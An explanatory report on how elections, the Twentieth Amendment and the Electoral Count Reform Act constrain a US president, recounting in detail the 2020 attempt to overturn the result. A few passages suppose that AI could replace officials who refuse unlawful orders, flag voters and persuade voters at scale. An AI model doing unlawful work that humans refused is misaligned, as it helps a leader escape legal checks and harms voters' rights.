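# Elections, term limits and the peaceful transfer of power as checks on a US president using AI

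## How a presidency ends, and where AI might matter

A US president serves a four-year term, and states and localities run the presidential elections. The Twenty-Second Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and power passes to the new president on a fixed timetable. These rules came under open strain after Donald Trump lost the 2020 election to Joe Biden and tried to reverse the result. Trump left office in January 2021, won the 2024 election and is now in his second term.

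AI software can now compare millions of records, argue with voters one at a time and do a lot of office work. A president who did not want to leave office might use each of these abilities. How much they would help depends on how the rules for ending a presidency work, and in particular on who has to act for it to end.

### The president's small part in elections

Under the Constitution's Elections Clause, which the Heritage Foundation's *Election Regulations* reprints, each state's legislature sets the times, places and manner of Senate and House elections. Congress may override nearly all of those rules by passing a law.

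The presidency works differently, because Americans do not vote for a president directly. Voters tell their state which candidate to support, according to the National Archives' *Electoral College Timeline of Events*. The state then acts through electors, the people chosen to cast its votes for president. All 538 electors together are called the Electoral College. *The Electoral College* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains that a state gets as many electors as it has senators and representatives, the District of Columbia gets three, and a candidate needs 270 electoral votes to win.

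Under the Electors Clause, each state appoints its electors "in such Manner as the Legislature thereof may direct". Every state now uses a popular vote, but the clause does not require one, and legislatures commonly picked electors themselves until the mid-1800s. A legislature could in principle do so again, but not after seeing a result it disliked, because federal law requires states to appoint electors under laws enacted before election day. Congress's express power over the choice of electors is limited to timing. It sets when states choose them and the single day on which they all vote (Heritage Foundation, *The Presidential Electors Timing Clause*).

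None of these provisions gives the president a role. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reads the Elections Clause as giving legislatures, not the executive, the power to regulate elections. Judges have recently told Trump much the same. In October 2025, US District Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly stopped him from requiring proof of citizenship on the federal voter registration form. She wrote that "the Constitution assigns no direct role to the President" on voter qualifications and federal election procedures, as quoted in OPB's *Federal judge rules Trump can’t require citizenship proof* (2025).

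In July 2026 a federal appeals panel in Washington wrote that the Constitution gives the president "no express authority over the conduct of elections", but it still ruled for Trump, at least for the moment. The panel, with two judges appointed by Barack Obama and one by Trump, refused to block his order restricting mail voting because the challengers had asked too early, according to WTOP News' *Court panel declines to block Trump’s mail ballot order* (2026). A different appeals panel, ruling on the same order as the midterms approached, agreed with the challengers that the president cannot regulate states' election policy. The Supreme Court was still considering the case at that point, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court hands Trump a loss on mail voting* (2026), so the principle rested on the Constitution's text and lower-court rulings.

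A president with no formal role can still have a good deal of influence. He directs the Justice Department, which can sue states. He might also use other parts of the government, as the mail voting order shows. It instructed the Postal Service to deliver ballots only to people on a federal list of eligible voters.

### Noon on 20 January

State officials sometimes postpone elections. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Louisiana's governor delayed the state's presidential primary by more than two months. The Congressional Research Service's *Postponing Federal Elections and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) concluded that a president could not do the same to the November general election, because Congress set the date by statute and only Congress can change it. More than 100 statutes give a president special powers in a national emergency, but none includes a power to postpone or cancel a state's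 choice of electors. The country has never moved a presidential election because of an emergency, including wars and pandemics.

Current law allows some flexibility, but gives it to the states. A state that chooses electors by popular vote may extend the voting period if "extraordinary and catastrophic" events make it necessary and the state's own law already allowed for this before election day.

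Cancelling the election would not extend a sitting president's term. Under the Twentieth Amendment, the terms of the president and vice president "shall end at noon on the 20th ..." (quoted in the Constitution Annotated's *Commencement of the Terms of Office*, 2002). The amendment attaches no conditions, so the term ends even if the president refuses to concede, no successor is ready, or no election was held. The Congressional Research Service found no legal provision that would let a president stay longer, even in a national emergency, without a new constitutional amendment.

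If no candidate had won by 20 January 2029, because too many states had failed to vote or the House had deadlocked, somebody would still have to act as president. If the Senate had chosen a vice president, that person would take over. Otherwise the job would go to the Speaker of the House, who would have to resign from Congress and would serve only until a president or vice president qualified. House terms expire on 3 January, so there might be no Speaker if the congressional elections had collapsed too. Two-thirds of the senators would still be in office, however, and next in line is the president pro tempore, a senator who presides when the vice president is absent. The cabinet comes after that, starting with the secretary of state.

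Some of these outcomes might benefit the incumbent's party, since the Speaker could be an ally and the cabinet consists of people the incumbent appointed. But the incumbent would be out of office in all of them. The amendment's weakness is that it works only if officials, soldiers and guards treat the former president as a private citizen once the term ends at noon.

### The calendar for 2028–29

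Federal law sets the timing of most of the steps before that by rule, not by calendar date. The rules are in *Presidential Elections and Vacancies* (2022), in Title 3 of the U.S. Code, and give the following dates for the 2028 election.

| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 November 2028 | Voters choose electors | Tuesday after the first Monday in November (3 U.S.C. §§ 1, 21) |
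| Wednesday 13 December 2028 | Last day for states to certify their electors | Six days before the electors meet (§ 5) |
| Tuesday 19 December 2028 | Electors vote | First Tuesday after the second Wednesday in December (§ 7) |
| Saturday 6 January 2029 | Congress counts the electors' votes | Sixth day of January (§ 15) |
| Saturday 20 January 2029, noon | The old term ends and the new one begins | Twentieth Amendment |

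The Congressional Research Service also gives 19 December for the electors' vote. Guides written before 2022 put that meeting on a Monday, but Congress has since moved it to a Tuesday. The 6 January count is the most likely to shift, since that day is a Saturday and Congress may prefer not to meet then. Congress changed the day of the count by law for 1985, 1989, 1997, 2009 and 2013, each time by a few days at most.

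The 36 days after the election are the busiest. Local boards count the ballots and certify the results, officially declaring them final, and the state then does the same for the statewide result. Each state sets its own certification deadlines, according to News From The States' *The election is over. What’s supposed to happen next for Congress?* (2026). The governor, or another state executive if state law expressly says so, then issues a certificate of ascertainment, which names the electors the state's voters chose. It must list the vote totals and carry the state seal and at least one security feature. The governor sends it to the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives.

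The electors meet separately in their own states, on 19 December in 2028, and sign six copies of their votes. One copy goes to the president of the Senate (normally the vice president), two to the state's chief election officer, two to the Archivist and one to a federal judge. If no copy from a state has reached Washington by the fourth Wednesday in December (the 27th in 2028), federal officials must ask the state for its copy and can send a messenger to the judge for another. Losing or seizing a single set of papers would therefore have very little effect.

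On 6 January the two houses of Congress meet to count the electoral votes. The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 (ECRA) tightened the rules for this count and, among other things, confines the vice president to a ministerial role. If nobody has a majority, the House picks the president, with one vote for each state's delegation, and the Senate picks the vice president.

The new Congress, which takes office on 3 January, counts the electoral votes. Voters will therefore elect the whole House on the same day in 2028 that they choose the electors. Senators elected in November 2026 will still be serving, so that midterm has some bearing on how the next presidency begins.

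### Four ways to try to stay

A sitting president has no official role in this sequence. Other people vote, count, certify, sign and tally. An incumbent who wanted to stay in office, or hand it to a chosen successor who had not won it, would have to try to change who can vote, what voters believe, or the count or its certification, or else ignore the result.

Changes to who can vote mostly happen before election day, through voter rolls, identification rules and restrictions on mail ballots. Much of this is legitimate. States have to remove people who have died or moved, and a strict rule isn't necessarily an attempt to manipulate the election. The worry is that eligible voters will lose their registration, by mistake or by design. Courts have time to correct a bad rule months before a vote, but a voter may not learn of a mistake until they get to the polling place.

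Every campaign tries to change what voters believe, and an incumbent who wins by persuasion has won fairly. Changing voters' beliefs is the hardest of the four to police, because the election still happens on schedule and misled voters still cast valid ballots. It becomes a problem when it relies on deception, or when an incumbent uses government resources for his own campaign. After the vote, a claim of fraud that enough people believe also makes it easier for a local board or a member of Congress to refuse to accept the result.

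The count and its certification are a much smaller target, involving local boards, state officials, judges and members of Congress who act between 7 November and 6 January. Pressure on them can be political, such as a phone call to a state official, or come through the legal system. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, The Korea Times' *How Trump could interfere in US midterm elections* listed possible federal warrants for ballots or voting machines and a Justice Department lawsuit to delay certification of a Senate race in Alaska. Experts cited in the article say that federal law does not let the department block certification, and that courts can order officials to complete it.

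Ignoring the election result means staying in the White House after noon on 20 January without having won. No reading of the law justifies that. It would be a self-coup, in which a leader who already holds office lawfully seizes unlawful power. Staying on is the clearest case, but an incumbent who forced officials to falsify a count would also be attempting a self-coup. Winning votes by argument, however unpleasant, would not count, and neither would lawfully changing the voting rules.

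These methods can support one another. A list of suspected non-citizens can be used to decide who can vote and, once ballots are in, to contest the count. The Justice Department demanded that California set aside the ballots of about 20,000 people it suspected of being non-citizens, and made a similar demand of Washington state for more than 400 people. The Korea Times reports that the Supreme Court rejected the California request the day before the election and that Washington state refused. The White House says it is protecting election security. According to the same report, studies have repeatedly found that voting by non-citizens is exceptionally rare.

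Nothing in that report concerns AI, and an incumbent could attempt all of this without it. AI matters only if it loosens a constraint that has so far held incumbents back. It could compare whole voter rolls with government databases and flag supposedly ineligible people faster than any human staff could check them. It could try to persuade millions of voters through separate, tailored conversations for very little money. It could also do work that officials might refuse to do, so that an unlawful order would need fewer willing people to carry it out.

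## The attempt to overturn the 2020 election

In the two months after the November 2020 election, Trump and his allies asked judges, county boards, governors, legislators, Justice Department lawyers and Vice President Mike Pence to help keep him in office. Most of them had some official power that he lacked, and most refused. No AI system at the time could have done their jobs for him, so the episode gives a fair idea of how many willing people an incumbent needed to stay in office after losing.

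Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. A House committee of seven Democrats and two Republicans, both critics of Trump, published its report in December 2022. Liz Cheney, the committee's Republican vice chair, wrote in her *Foreword* to the report that the committee deliberately relied on Republican witnesses, including two of Trump's attorneys general and his White House counsel. Jack Smith, the special counsel who ran the federal criminal case, submitted his report in January 2025.

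### What Trump claimed and what the courts found

At 2.21 a.m. on election night, with millions of votes uncounted, Trump claimed that he had won and that fraud was under way. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to vote by mail that year, and several swing states counted those ballots last, so his early lead shrank as the count went on. His campaign manager had told him to expect this, according to *The Big Lie*, a chapter of the House January 6 committee's report. On 6 November the campaign's data expert told him he was going to lose.

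Trump says he won and the Democrats stole the election. He said mail ballots were corrupt, that "dumps" of votes had appeared late in the count, and that voting machines made by Dominion had switched votes. On 27 December two senior Justice Department officials spent about two hours on the phone with him, going through claims about suitcases of ballots, dead voters and places with more votes than voters. The officials told him that investigators had found nothing to support these claims. He replied, "You guys may not be following the internet the way I do." In 2026 his Justice Department seized the 2020 ballots of Fulton County, Georgia, but the department's investigation had yet to produce evidence of the fraud he alleges, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

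Trump and his allies filed 62 lawsuits between 4 November 2020 and 6 January 2021 and lost 61 of them. The one success, in Pennsylvania, affected few votes and involved no finding of fraud. In every state where they sued, at least one judge examined the allegations and explained why they failed. Trump complained that no judge had "had the courage" to hear his evidence. His complaint has a little truth to it, because the House January 6 committee counted only 30 cases that judges dismissed after a hearing on the merits, about half the total.

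In Arizona, a state judge held a two-day trial and found no misconduct, fraud or illegal votes. The state's supreme court, whose seven justices were all appointed by Republican governors, upheld the ruling unanimously. A federal appeals court rejected the Trump campaign's Pennsylvania case in an opinion by a Trump appointee, who wrote that "calling an election unfair does not make it so". A Wisconsin judge wrote that he had let the plaintiff make his case and that the plaintiff had "lost on the merits". Jason Miller, a senior campaign adviser, thought there were fair questions about voting rules that states changed during the pandemic, but he told the committee that fraud and irregularities were not enough to overturn the result, and that he had told Trump so several times.

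### County boards, governors and legislatures

While the lawsuits were failing, Trump's side also tried to stop officials from certifying the results. On 17 November the Board of Canvassers in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, met to certify the county's vote. Michigan's supreme court had described this job as clerical more than a century earlier. The board's two Republicans, Monica Palmer and William Hartmann, voted against certifying, then voted for it after a short break. About 20 minutes later they took a call from Trump and Ronna McDaniel, who chaired the Republican National Committee. By the next evening both had signed affidavits withdrawing their votes, which had no legal effect, according to *I Just Want to Find 11,780 Votes*, another chapter of the House January 6 committee's report. Palmer said that the call was not pressure and that Trump was worried about her safety.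 The committee never learned exactly what Trump said.

In Maricopa County, Arizona, the chair of the state Republican Party asked two supervisors to delay certification. The board of four Republicans and one Democrat questioned staff for about two hours, then certified the results unanimously. State law required the board to act that day, and the two supervisors said they had no reason to doubt the count. When Arizona's Republican governor, Doug Ducey, signed the statewide certification on 30 November, his phone played "Hail to the Chief", his ringtone for Trump, and he silenced it on camera. Ducey says Trump did not ask him to withhold the certification when they spoke later. That evening Trump accused him on Twitter of "rushing to put a Democrat in office".

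After certification, Trump turned to state legislatures. His lawyers Rudy Giuliani and Jenna Ellis argued that since the Constitution lets legislatures decide how to appoint electors, they could take the choice back from the voters at any time. Federal law does not let a legislature do this after election day. The campaign nonetheless tried to contact more than 190 Republican legislators in Arizona, Georgia and Michigan. The House January 6 committee estimated that Trump or his inner circle made at least 200 attempts to pressure or condemn state and local officials in the two months between the election and January 6.

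Trump invited Michigan's legislative leaders to the White House on 20 November. Mike Shirkey, who led the state senate, told Trump he had lost and said he would not break Michigan law. Bryan Cutler, speaker of Pennsylvania's House, said he could not reconvene the legislature without an order from the governor and a petition from a supermajority of its members. In Arizona, House Speaker Rusty Bowers asked for proof of fraud and never got any. He testified that Giuliani told him, "we've got lots of theories, we just don't have the evidence." Bowers said that replacing the electors would break his oath. John Eastman, a law professor advising Trump, later urged him to hold a vote on replacing them anyway and let the courts decide. Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, declined to call a special session, saying the courts would immediately block its decision.

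On 2 January 2021, after at least 18 attempts, Trump reached Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state and chief election official, by phone. He asked Raffensperger to "find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's margin in the state, and suggested that Raffensperger and his lawyer risked criminal liability. Georgia had already recounted every ballot by hand. Raffensperger refused, and later wrote that he took the call as a threat. Trump could not remove Raffensperger, but he controlled the Justice Department, which could have investigated him.

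Refusing could be frightening. Al Schmidt, a Republican election commissioner in Philadelphia, received threats after Trump criticised him by name. The threats listed his relatives' names and ages and included pictures of his home. The Trump campaign published Shirkey's mobile number, and he received nearly 4,000 text messages. Kim Ward, who led Pennsylvania's senate Republicans, said that if she had refused to sign a letter urging Congress to object to the state's electoral votes, "I'd get my house bombed tonight." Cutler signed the letter, although he told the committee he knew of no fraud large enough to change the result.

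### The alternate electors

The real electors voted on 14 December. Trump's side also arranged for his would-be electors to sign certificates in seven states he had lost: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Smith concluded that the certificates were meant to pass as legitimate, according to Courthouse News Service. Signing them required no legal power. Once a state has certified its result, the losing candidate's electors have no role.

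The certificates might still have been useful at the count on 6 January. Soon after the election, Christopher Ruddy, head of the conservative news channel Newsmax, had passed Trump's advisers a memo recommending that Republican legislatures choose rival electors and predicting this might produce "a cat-fight in Congress wherein VP Pence is Presiding". No legislature adopted a rival slate. Some of the signers may not have known how the campaign would use their signatures. Andrew Hitt, the chair of Wisconsin's Republican Party and one of the signers, told the committee he had understood that the votes would count only if a court ruled for Trump.

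### The draft order to seize voting machines

By 18 December Trump was considering using the military. He met in the Oval Office with Sidney Powell, a lawyer promoting the claims about Dominion, and several of her allies. A draft executive order dated two days earlier would have told the defense secretary to seize voting machines and created a special counsel to oversee the work. The draft cited emergency powers over foreign interference as its authority, even though the machines belonged to states and counties.

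Pat Cipollone, the White House counsel, and Eric Herschmann, a senior adviser, argued against it. Herschmann pointed out that Trump's lawyers had lost in court, and Powell answered that the judges were corrupt. "Every one?" Herschmann asked, including "the ones we appointed?" Trump never signed the order, but his advisers had no power to stop him from signing it. If he had, the defense secretary and then the officers who received the order would have had to decide whether to carry it out, and nobody knows what they would have done.

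### The Justice Department

The Justice Department had no power to change the result, but it could have made Trump's claims more credible. William Barr, the attorney general until he resigned in December, had allowed prosecutors to investigate fraud allegations before the results were final. He wanted to be able to say that the department had looked and found nothing. If he had not been able to say so, he testified, "I'm not sure we would have had a transition at all" (quoted in the House January 6 committee's *Hearing on the January 6th Investigation*, 2022).

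Jeffrey Rosen replaced Barr as acting attorney general, with Richard Donoghue as his deputy. The White House sent the department a 54-page complaint to file, requesting that the Supreme Court discard the electoral votes of six states that Trump had lost and order a special presidential election there, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *President Trump Pressure Campaign on the Department of Justice* (2021). The department did not file it. On the call of 27 December, Rosen told Trump that the department could not and would not "snap its fingers" and change the outcome. Trump did not expect it to, but wanted officials to "just say that the election was corrupt + leave the rest to me", according to Donoghue's notes, which Good Morning America published.

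One official, Jeffrey Clark, was willing. He ran the department's civil and environmental divisions and had met Trump without telling Rosen. On 28 December, Clark (2020) emailed Rosen and Donoghue a draft letter to Georgia's leaders for all three men to sign, under the subject line *Two Urgent Action Items*. In the draft, the department claimed to have "identified significant concerns" about the election and recommended a special session to consider new electors. Clark also asked for a classified briefing on how the emergency powers over foreign interference might apply, and passed on a claim that a Dominion machine had connected to the internet through a smart thermostat, with a trail leading to China. Donoghue (2020) replied little more than an hour later, in *RE: Two Urgent Action Items*, that there was "no chance" he would sign. Rosen refused the same evening.

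Trump then offered Rosen's job to Clark, on the understanding that Clark would send the letter. Rosen and Donoghue confronted Trump and Clark in the Oval Office on 3 January. Clark told Trump that "history is calling", according to a deposition reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). Donoghue warned of "hundreds and hundreds of resignations" within days, as he recalled in testimony broadcast by Democracy Now!. An aide had already drafted an email, now public (Justice Department, 2021), announcing that Trump had removed Rosen and that Donoghue was resigning. Cipollone threatened to resign too.

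Trump backed down. According to Donoghue's account in E&E News, Trump told Clark that everyone else would leave and "the bureaucracy will eat you alive". The Senate Judiciary Committee's Republican minority staff (2021) interpreted these events as a president listening to his lawyers. They pointed out that Trump twice rejected Clark's letter, that Clark had called the ideas his own, and that Trump accepted Rosen's advice not to sue. All of that may be true, but their account omits that Trump had first offered Clark the job and that the advice came with a threat to resign.

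### Pence and the attack on the Capitol

The last official Trump needed was Pence, who would preside over the count on 6 January. At a meeting on 4 January, Eastman said that Pence could reject Biden's electors outright or send the rival slates back to the state legislatures. Rejecting Biden's electors would probably have sent the choice of president to the House, where Republicans controlled most state delegations, according to a passage of Smith's report in Just Security.

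Pence had already confirmed that no state had competing electors. In an account quoted by emptywheel, he says Eastman repeatedly described the argument as only a legal theory. Eastman disputes how critics describe his role, and wrote in the Claremont Review of Books that his most aggressive memo was for discussion only and did not reflect the advice he gave Pence. Eastman and Greg Jacob, Pence's counsel, were still arguing by email on the afternoon of 6 January (*Pennsylvania letter*, 2021). Jacob asked whether Eastman had ever told Trump that the vice president could not decide the matter alone, since Trump and his surrogates had been claiming the opposite all week.

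Pence refused, and Trump had no power to dismiss him. Congress later wrote the limits on the vice president's role into the Electoral Count Reform Act.

Trump had called supporters to Washington, and after he spoke to them a mob broke into the Capitol and stopped the electoral vote count. The mob came within about 40 feet of Pence, the House January 6 committee found. For hours Trump watched on television without telling the rioters to leave, despite pleas from his staff. The committee's *Introductory Material to the Final Report of the Select Committee* quotes testimony from Stephen Ayres, one of the rioters, that he had been "hanging on every word" from Trump. Trump's defenders say he told the crowd to march "peacefully and patriotically". A Colorado trial judge found that he knew violence was possible and had "actively primed the anger of his extremist supporters", in a ruling quoted by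 CREW (2026), a watchdog group. The US Supreme Court later reversed Colorado's decision to keep him off the ballot, without deciding whether he had engaged in insurrection.

Congress resumed that evening and confirmed Biden's win early on 7 January. Even after the attack, 147 Republican members voted to reject the electoral votes of at least one state.

### Who refused and who agreed

| Step | People approached | Their legal power | Who chose them | What they did, and why |
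|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | State and federal judges | Could void votes or block certification | Presidents, governors or voters; Trump could not remove them | Ruled against Trump's side in 61 of 62 cases, mostly for want of evidence or a valid legal claim |
| County certification, Michigan | Palmer and Hartmann, Wayne County canvassers | A clerical duty to certify | County commissioners | Refused to certify, then certified, then tried to withdraw, with no legal effect |
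| County certification, Arizona | Maricopa County supervisors | Certify the county's result | County voters | Certified; state law required it and they had no reason to doubt the count |
| State certification | Governor Ducey | Sign Arizona's result | State voters | Signed, citing state law and his oath |
| New electors | Legislative leaders in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Arizona | None to replace electors after the vote | Voters and fellow legislators | Refused, citing the law, their oaths or the lack of evidence |
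| Special session | Governor Kemp | Call Georgia's legislature into session | State voters | Refused; said new electors would be unlawful |
| "Find" votes | Raffensperger | Oversee Georgia's elections | State voters | Refused; a hand recount had confirmed the result |
| Alternate electors | Trump's would-be electors in seven states | None | Party | Signed; at least one understood it as a precaution for a court win |
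| Voting machines | Cipollone and Herschmann, White House advisers | Only to advise | Trump | Objected; Trump did not sign the order |
| Justice Department | Rosen and Donoghue | Sue, investigate and speak for the department | Trump | Refused; their investigations had found no decisive fraud |
| Justice Department | Clark | Send the letter, if Trump promoted him | Trump | Agreed; Trump dropped the plan when others threatened to resign |
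| Electoral count | Pence | Preside and open the certificates | Voters, on Trump's ticket; Trump could not dismiss him | Refused; he did not accept that he had the power |
| Electoral count | Republican members of Congress | Object and vote on objections | Voters | 147 voted to reject some votes, too few to succeed |
| Capitol attack | Trump's supporters | None | Nobody | A mob stopped the count for several hours |

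### Institutions or individuals

Pat McCrory, a former Republican governor of North Carolina who now campaigns against election conspiracy theories, told the Associated Press that the Constitution is "a cement wall". But the House committee concluded that the plan might have worked if enough state officials had gone along, and credited the "critical mass of honorable officials" who did not. If the system's structure stopped Trump, different officials in the same jobs should produce roughly the same result, but if particular people stopped him, a president might succeed in a later attempt by replacing them first.

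For the states, the table mostly supports McCrory. Biden had 306 electoral votes and needed 270. He could have lost any two of the states that Trump disputed and still won, since even losing Pennsylvania and Michigan, with 36 votes between them, would have left him with exactly 270. Trump therefore had to reverse the result in at least three states within a few weeks, through officials who in most cases did not owe him their jobs, and then win in court.

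One cooperative board could achieve little, since even Palmer and Hartmann's attempt to withdraw their votes had no effect. Alternate electors in seven states also did what the Trump campaign wanted, but the effort failed because no governor or legislature backed them.

The refusals weren't automatic, though. Cutler turned down a special session, then signed a letter asking Congress to object. Two canvassers changed position twice in about a day. The law set out these officials' duties, but some of them were plainly afraid of Trump's voters, and a few officials who were more frightened or more loyal to him would have made the fight much longer.

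It is harder to credit institutions with stopping Trump at the Justice Department. He could dismiss Rosen and Donoghue at will, and he had a replacement in the room. He backed down because of the number of people who would have left with them. The institution was partly responsible, because one loyal appointee cannot run a department whose senior staff have gone. But the threat worked only because those officials were prepared to resign and Trump cared what would happen if they did. He might have cared less if AI could have done their work.

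The department's refusal probably also made it easier for the states to refuse. Bowers kept asking for evidence, and state leaders in Michigan said publicly that they had seen none that would change the result. A Justice Department letter claiming "significant concerns" would have given them an official justification for giving in and made refusing look more partisan. Cheney, writing about the lawyers who blocked Clark's letters, said that "we do not know what would have happened" if they had gone out.

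Whether Pence's refusal was decisive is still disputed. Edward Foley, an election law scholar, argued on Election Law Blog that Eastman's plan would have failed even if Pence had followed it, because the House under Speaker Nancy Pelosi could have countered it using the Twentieth Amendment. If a deadlock had lasted until 20 January, Trump's term would have ended and Pelosi could have become acting president. Foley's argument seems right for 2021, but it depends on Democrats having held the House. A Speaker from the incumbent's own party might not have acted the same way, and the vice president's decision would then have mattered much more.

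The states' part of the system could probably keep working under different officials, but the Justice Department's part, whose officials the president chooses, might not.

### Pardons, prosecutions and dismissals

Punishment might discourage a second attempt. Smith charged Trump with four felonies over his efforts to overturn the result. The Supreme Court then ruled that presidents have immunity for some official acts, so Smith brought a narrower indictment, as the Criminal Law Library Blog's *Introduction to Volume one of the Department of Justice Report* describes. After Trump won the 2024 election, the Justice Department moved on 25 November to dismiss the case, because it has long held that it cannot prosecute a sitting president.

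Smith wrote that his evidence was strong enough "to obtain and sustain a conviction" and did not regard the dismissal as an exoneration, according to The Washington Times (2025). WHYY's *Special counsel Jack Smith says evidence against Trump was enough to convict* reported that Trump called him a "lamebrain prosecutor" who had failed to get to trial before an election that Trump won. No jury weighed the evidence. A future incumbent could reasonably conclude that winning the next election, or staying in office by other means, would end a federal case against them.

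On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the Capitol attack. He pardoned nearly all of them, commuted the sentences of 14 members of two far-right groups, the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys, and told the Justice Department to drop the remaining cases. Many had already spent years in prison, but anyone thinking of joining a similar mob now has reason to hope for a pardon if it succeeds, and perhaps even if it fails and the president later returns to office. Presidential pardons don't cover state crimes, so the threat of state prosecution still has some deterrent effect.

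A week after the pardons, the Justice Department moved to fire at least 12 officials who had worked for Smith, according to Michigan Public's *Justice Department moves to fire at least 12 officials who investigated Trump* (2025). Days later it dismissed prosecutors who had worked on the riot cases. Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, objected that the previous administration had moved them into permanent posts after Trump's win, and said he would not tolerate "subversive personnel actions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration fires prosecutors involved in Jan. 6 cases* (2025).

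Professional bodies that Trump does not control also acted against lawyers on his side. New York suspended Giuliani's licence, partly for false claims he made at the state hearings. The D.C. Board on Professional Responsibility's *Report and Recommendation of Hearing Committee Number Twelve* (2024) sets out the charges of attempted dishonesty that Clark faced over the Georgia letter. He is still contesting how investigators have treated him. In written answers to the Senate, Clark (2026) stressed that an appeals court had thrown out a subpoena from the disciplinary office.

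The biggest change since 2020 is in who works at the Justice Department. The Associated Press reported that Trump has pushed out career staff and brought people who helped him contest the 2020 result into his administration. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the department has also cut its Public Integrity Section, whose specialists often advised prosecutors not to intervene until results were certified, and Trump's political appointees now settle disputes between agents and prosecutors. Department officials say that local US attorneys are better placed to make charging decisions and that resolving such disputes is the deputy attorney general's job. Either way, a president who wanted a letter like Clark's today would probably find fewer people there willing to resign over it.

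## The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 and the gaps it leaves

Congress responded to the events of 2020 and 2021 by rewriting the law on how states certify electors and how Congress counts their votes. The new law, the ECRA, had the backing of both parties and passed in late December 2022 as part of a large spending bill. By that autumn, the Senate version had 39 cosponsors, including the leaders of both parties, and had cleared committee 14 to 1, according to *Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* (2022), a summary by Sen. Susan Collins, one of its lead sponsors.

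The Act covers only the states and Congress. A president could still have the Justice Department send a letter like Clark's, but state officials and members of Congress now have much less legal room to act on it.

### What the 1887 law left unclear

The ECRA overhauled the Electoral Count Act of 1887, which grew out of the disputed election of 1876. Congress had received rival sets of electoral votes from four states that year and had no agreed way to choose between them, as Schwartztol explains in *The Constitutional Underpinnings of the ECRA* (2024). The Twelfth Amendment has the president of the Senate open the certificates, "and the votes shall then be counted", but doesn't specify who counts them or who settles disputes. Justice Joseph Story, whom the Cato Institute quotes, thought the drafters had assumed that no such question could arise.

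The 1887 law answered some of these questions badly. A state that settled all its election disputes at least six days before the electors met could expect Congress to accept its result, but the law didn't define when a dispute was settled, and some state courts went on hearing cases after that date. Derek Muller (2025), in *Administering Presidential Elections and Counting Electoral Votes After Trump v. Anderson*, describes how Trump's lawyers tried to use this ambiguity. Kenneth Chesebro, who advised the campaign, wrote in December 2020 that it should have at least one lawsuit pending in each of six states on 6 January. The lawsuits only had to make the result look unsettled by then, even if none had succeeded.

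A separate provision from 1845 let a state legislature choose how to appoint electors at a later date if the state had "failed to make a choice" on election day. Congress had run-offs and bad weather in mind but never defined failure. Some partisans argued that a slow count or a dispute over the rules counted as failure, according to *Understanding the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* (2024), a guide by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that supported the reform.

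It also took only one representative and one senator to force both chambers to stop and debate an objection to a state's votes. The law gave the vice president only modest tasks, such as keeping order, but it didn't expressly rule out a larger role.

### What Congress changed

The ECRA repealed the "failed to make a choice" provision. The only exception left is the extra voting time that states may allow after a catastrophe. A legislature cannot use it to pick the electors itself, and Protect Democracy reads it as excluding claims of fraud.

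Under the Act, the governor must issue a certificate of ascertainment at least six days before the electors meet, and Congress must treat it as conclusive in identifying the state's electors. If a state or federal court orders a different certificate before the day the electors meet, that one replaces the governor's.

This makes it harder to keep contesting a lost election, but it can also make the result less accurate. In 1960 Hawaii first certified Richard Nixon's electors, then a recount found in late December that John F. Kennedy had won. Both sets of electors had voted on the proper day, and the state's certificate for Kennedy's electors was dated 4 January. Nixon, presiding as vice president, suggested counting Kennedy's votes, and nobody objected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* (2024). Today a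 state court ruling that came so late would not automatically displace the first certificate, so a mistaken result could stand even if an honest recount later corrected it.

The Act gives candidates a faster route to federal court if they think a governor has certified the wrong electors or refused to certify at all. Three judges hear the case, two from the regional appeals court and one from the district court. They must decide as quickly as they can, and the loser can ask the Supreme Court to review the decision directly. The timetable is meant to produce a final order by the day before the electors meet. A lawsuit over a certificate issued on the last permitted day would have about five days to get through every court.

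The fast track is narrow. It creates no new right to sue, so a candidate needs an existing claim under the Constitution or federal law, such as a denial of equal protection. Muller thinks it is open only to candidates whose electors would have won without the alleged error, which would exclude minor candidates. Ordinary recounts and election contests stay in state courts. The Congressional Research Service reported that nobody had used the fast track as of December 2024.

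When Congress counts electoral votes, the vice president now has "solely ministerial duties" and no power to accept or reject votes or to resolve disputes about them. Pence concluded in 2021 that he had no such power, while Trump was pressing him to use it. A vice president who tried to use it now would be breaking an explicit rule.

Members of Congress may object to electoral votes on only two grounds. They can claim that a state did not lawfully certify its electors (a certification objection) or that an elector's vote was not "regularly given" (a vote objection). Both grounds use wording from the 1887 law. An objection must be in writing and signed by at least one-fifth of the members of each chamber. The chambers then separate, debate for up to two hours on each state, and vote. Congress counts the disputed votes unless a majority of each chamber agrees to reject them.

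### The one-fifth threshold and the objections of 2021

An objection needs the signatures of one-fifth of the sworn members of each chamber. With all 435 House seats and 100 Senate seats filled, that is 87 representatives and 20 senators. Vacancies can lower these numbers, but it takes five empty seats in a chamber to reduce its requirement by one, to 86 in the House or 19 in the Senate. With four empty House seats, one-fifth of 431 is 86.2, so 87 representatives still have to sign.

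In January 2021, Republicans forced debates on the electoral votes of Arizona and Pennsylvania, claiming they were not "regularly given". Representative Paul Gosar and Senator Ted Cruz led the Arizona objection, and Representative Scott Perry and Senator Josh Hawley led the Pennsylvania objection. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service.

| | Arizona | Pennsylvania | Required under the ECRA |
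|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives who signed | 59, plus one who added a name later that day | 78 | 87 |
| Senators who signed | 8 | 1 | 20 |
| House vote to reject the electoral votes | 121 to 303 | 138 to 282 | Majority |
| Senate vote to reject the electoral votes | 6 to 93 | 7 to 92 | Majority |

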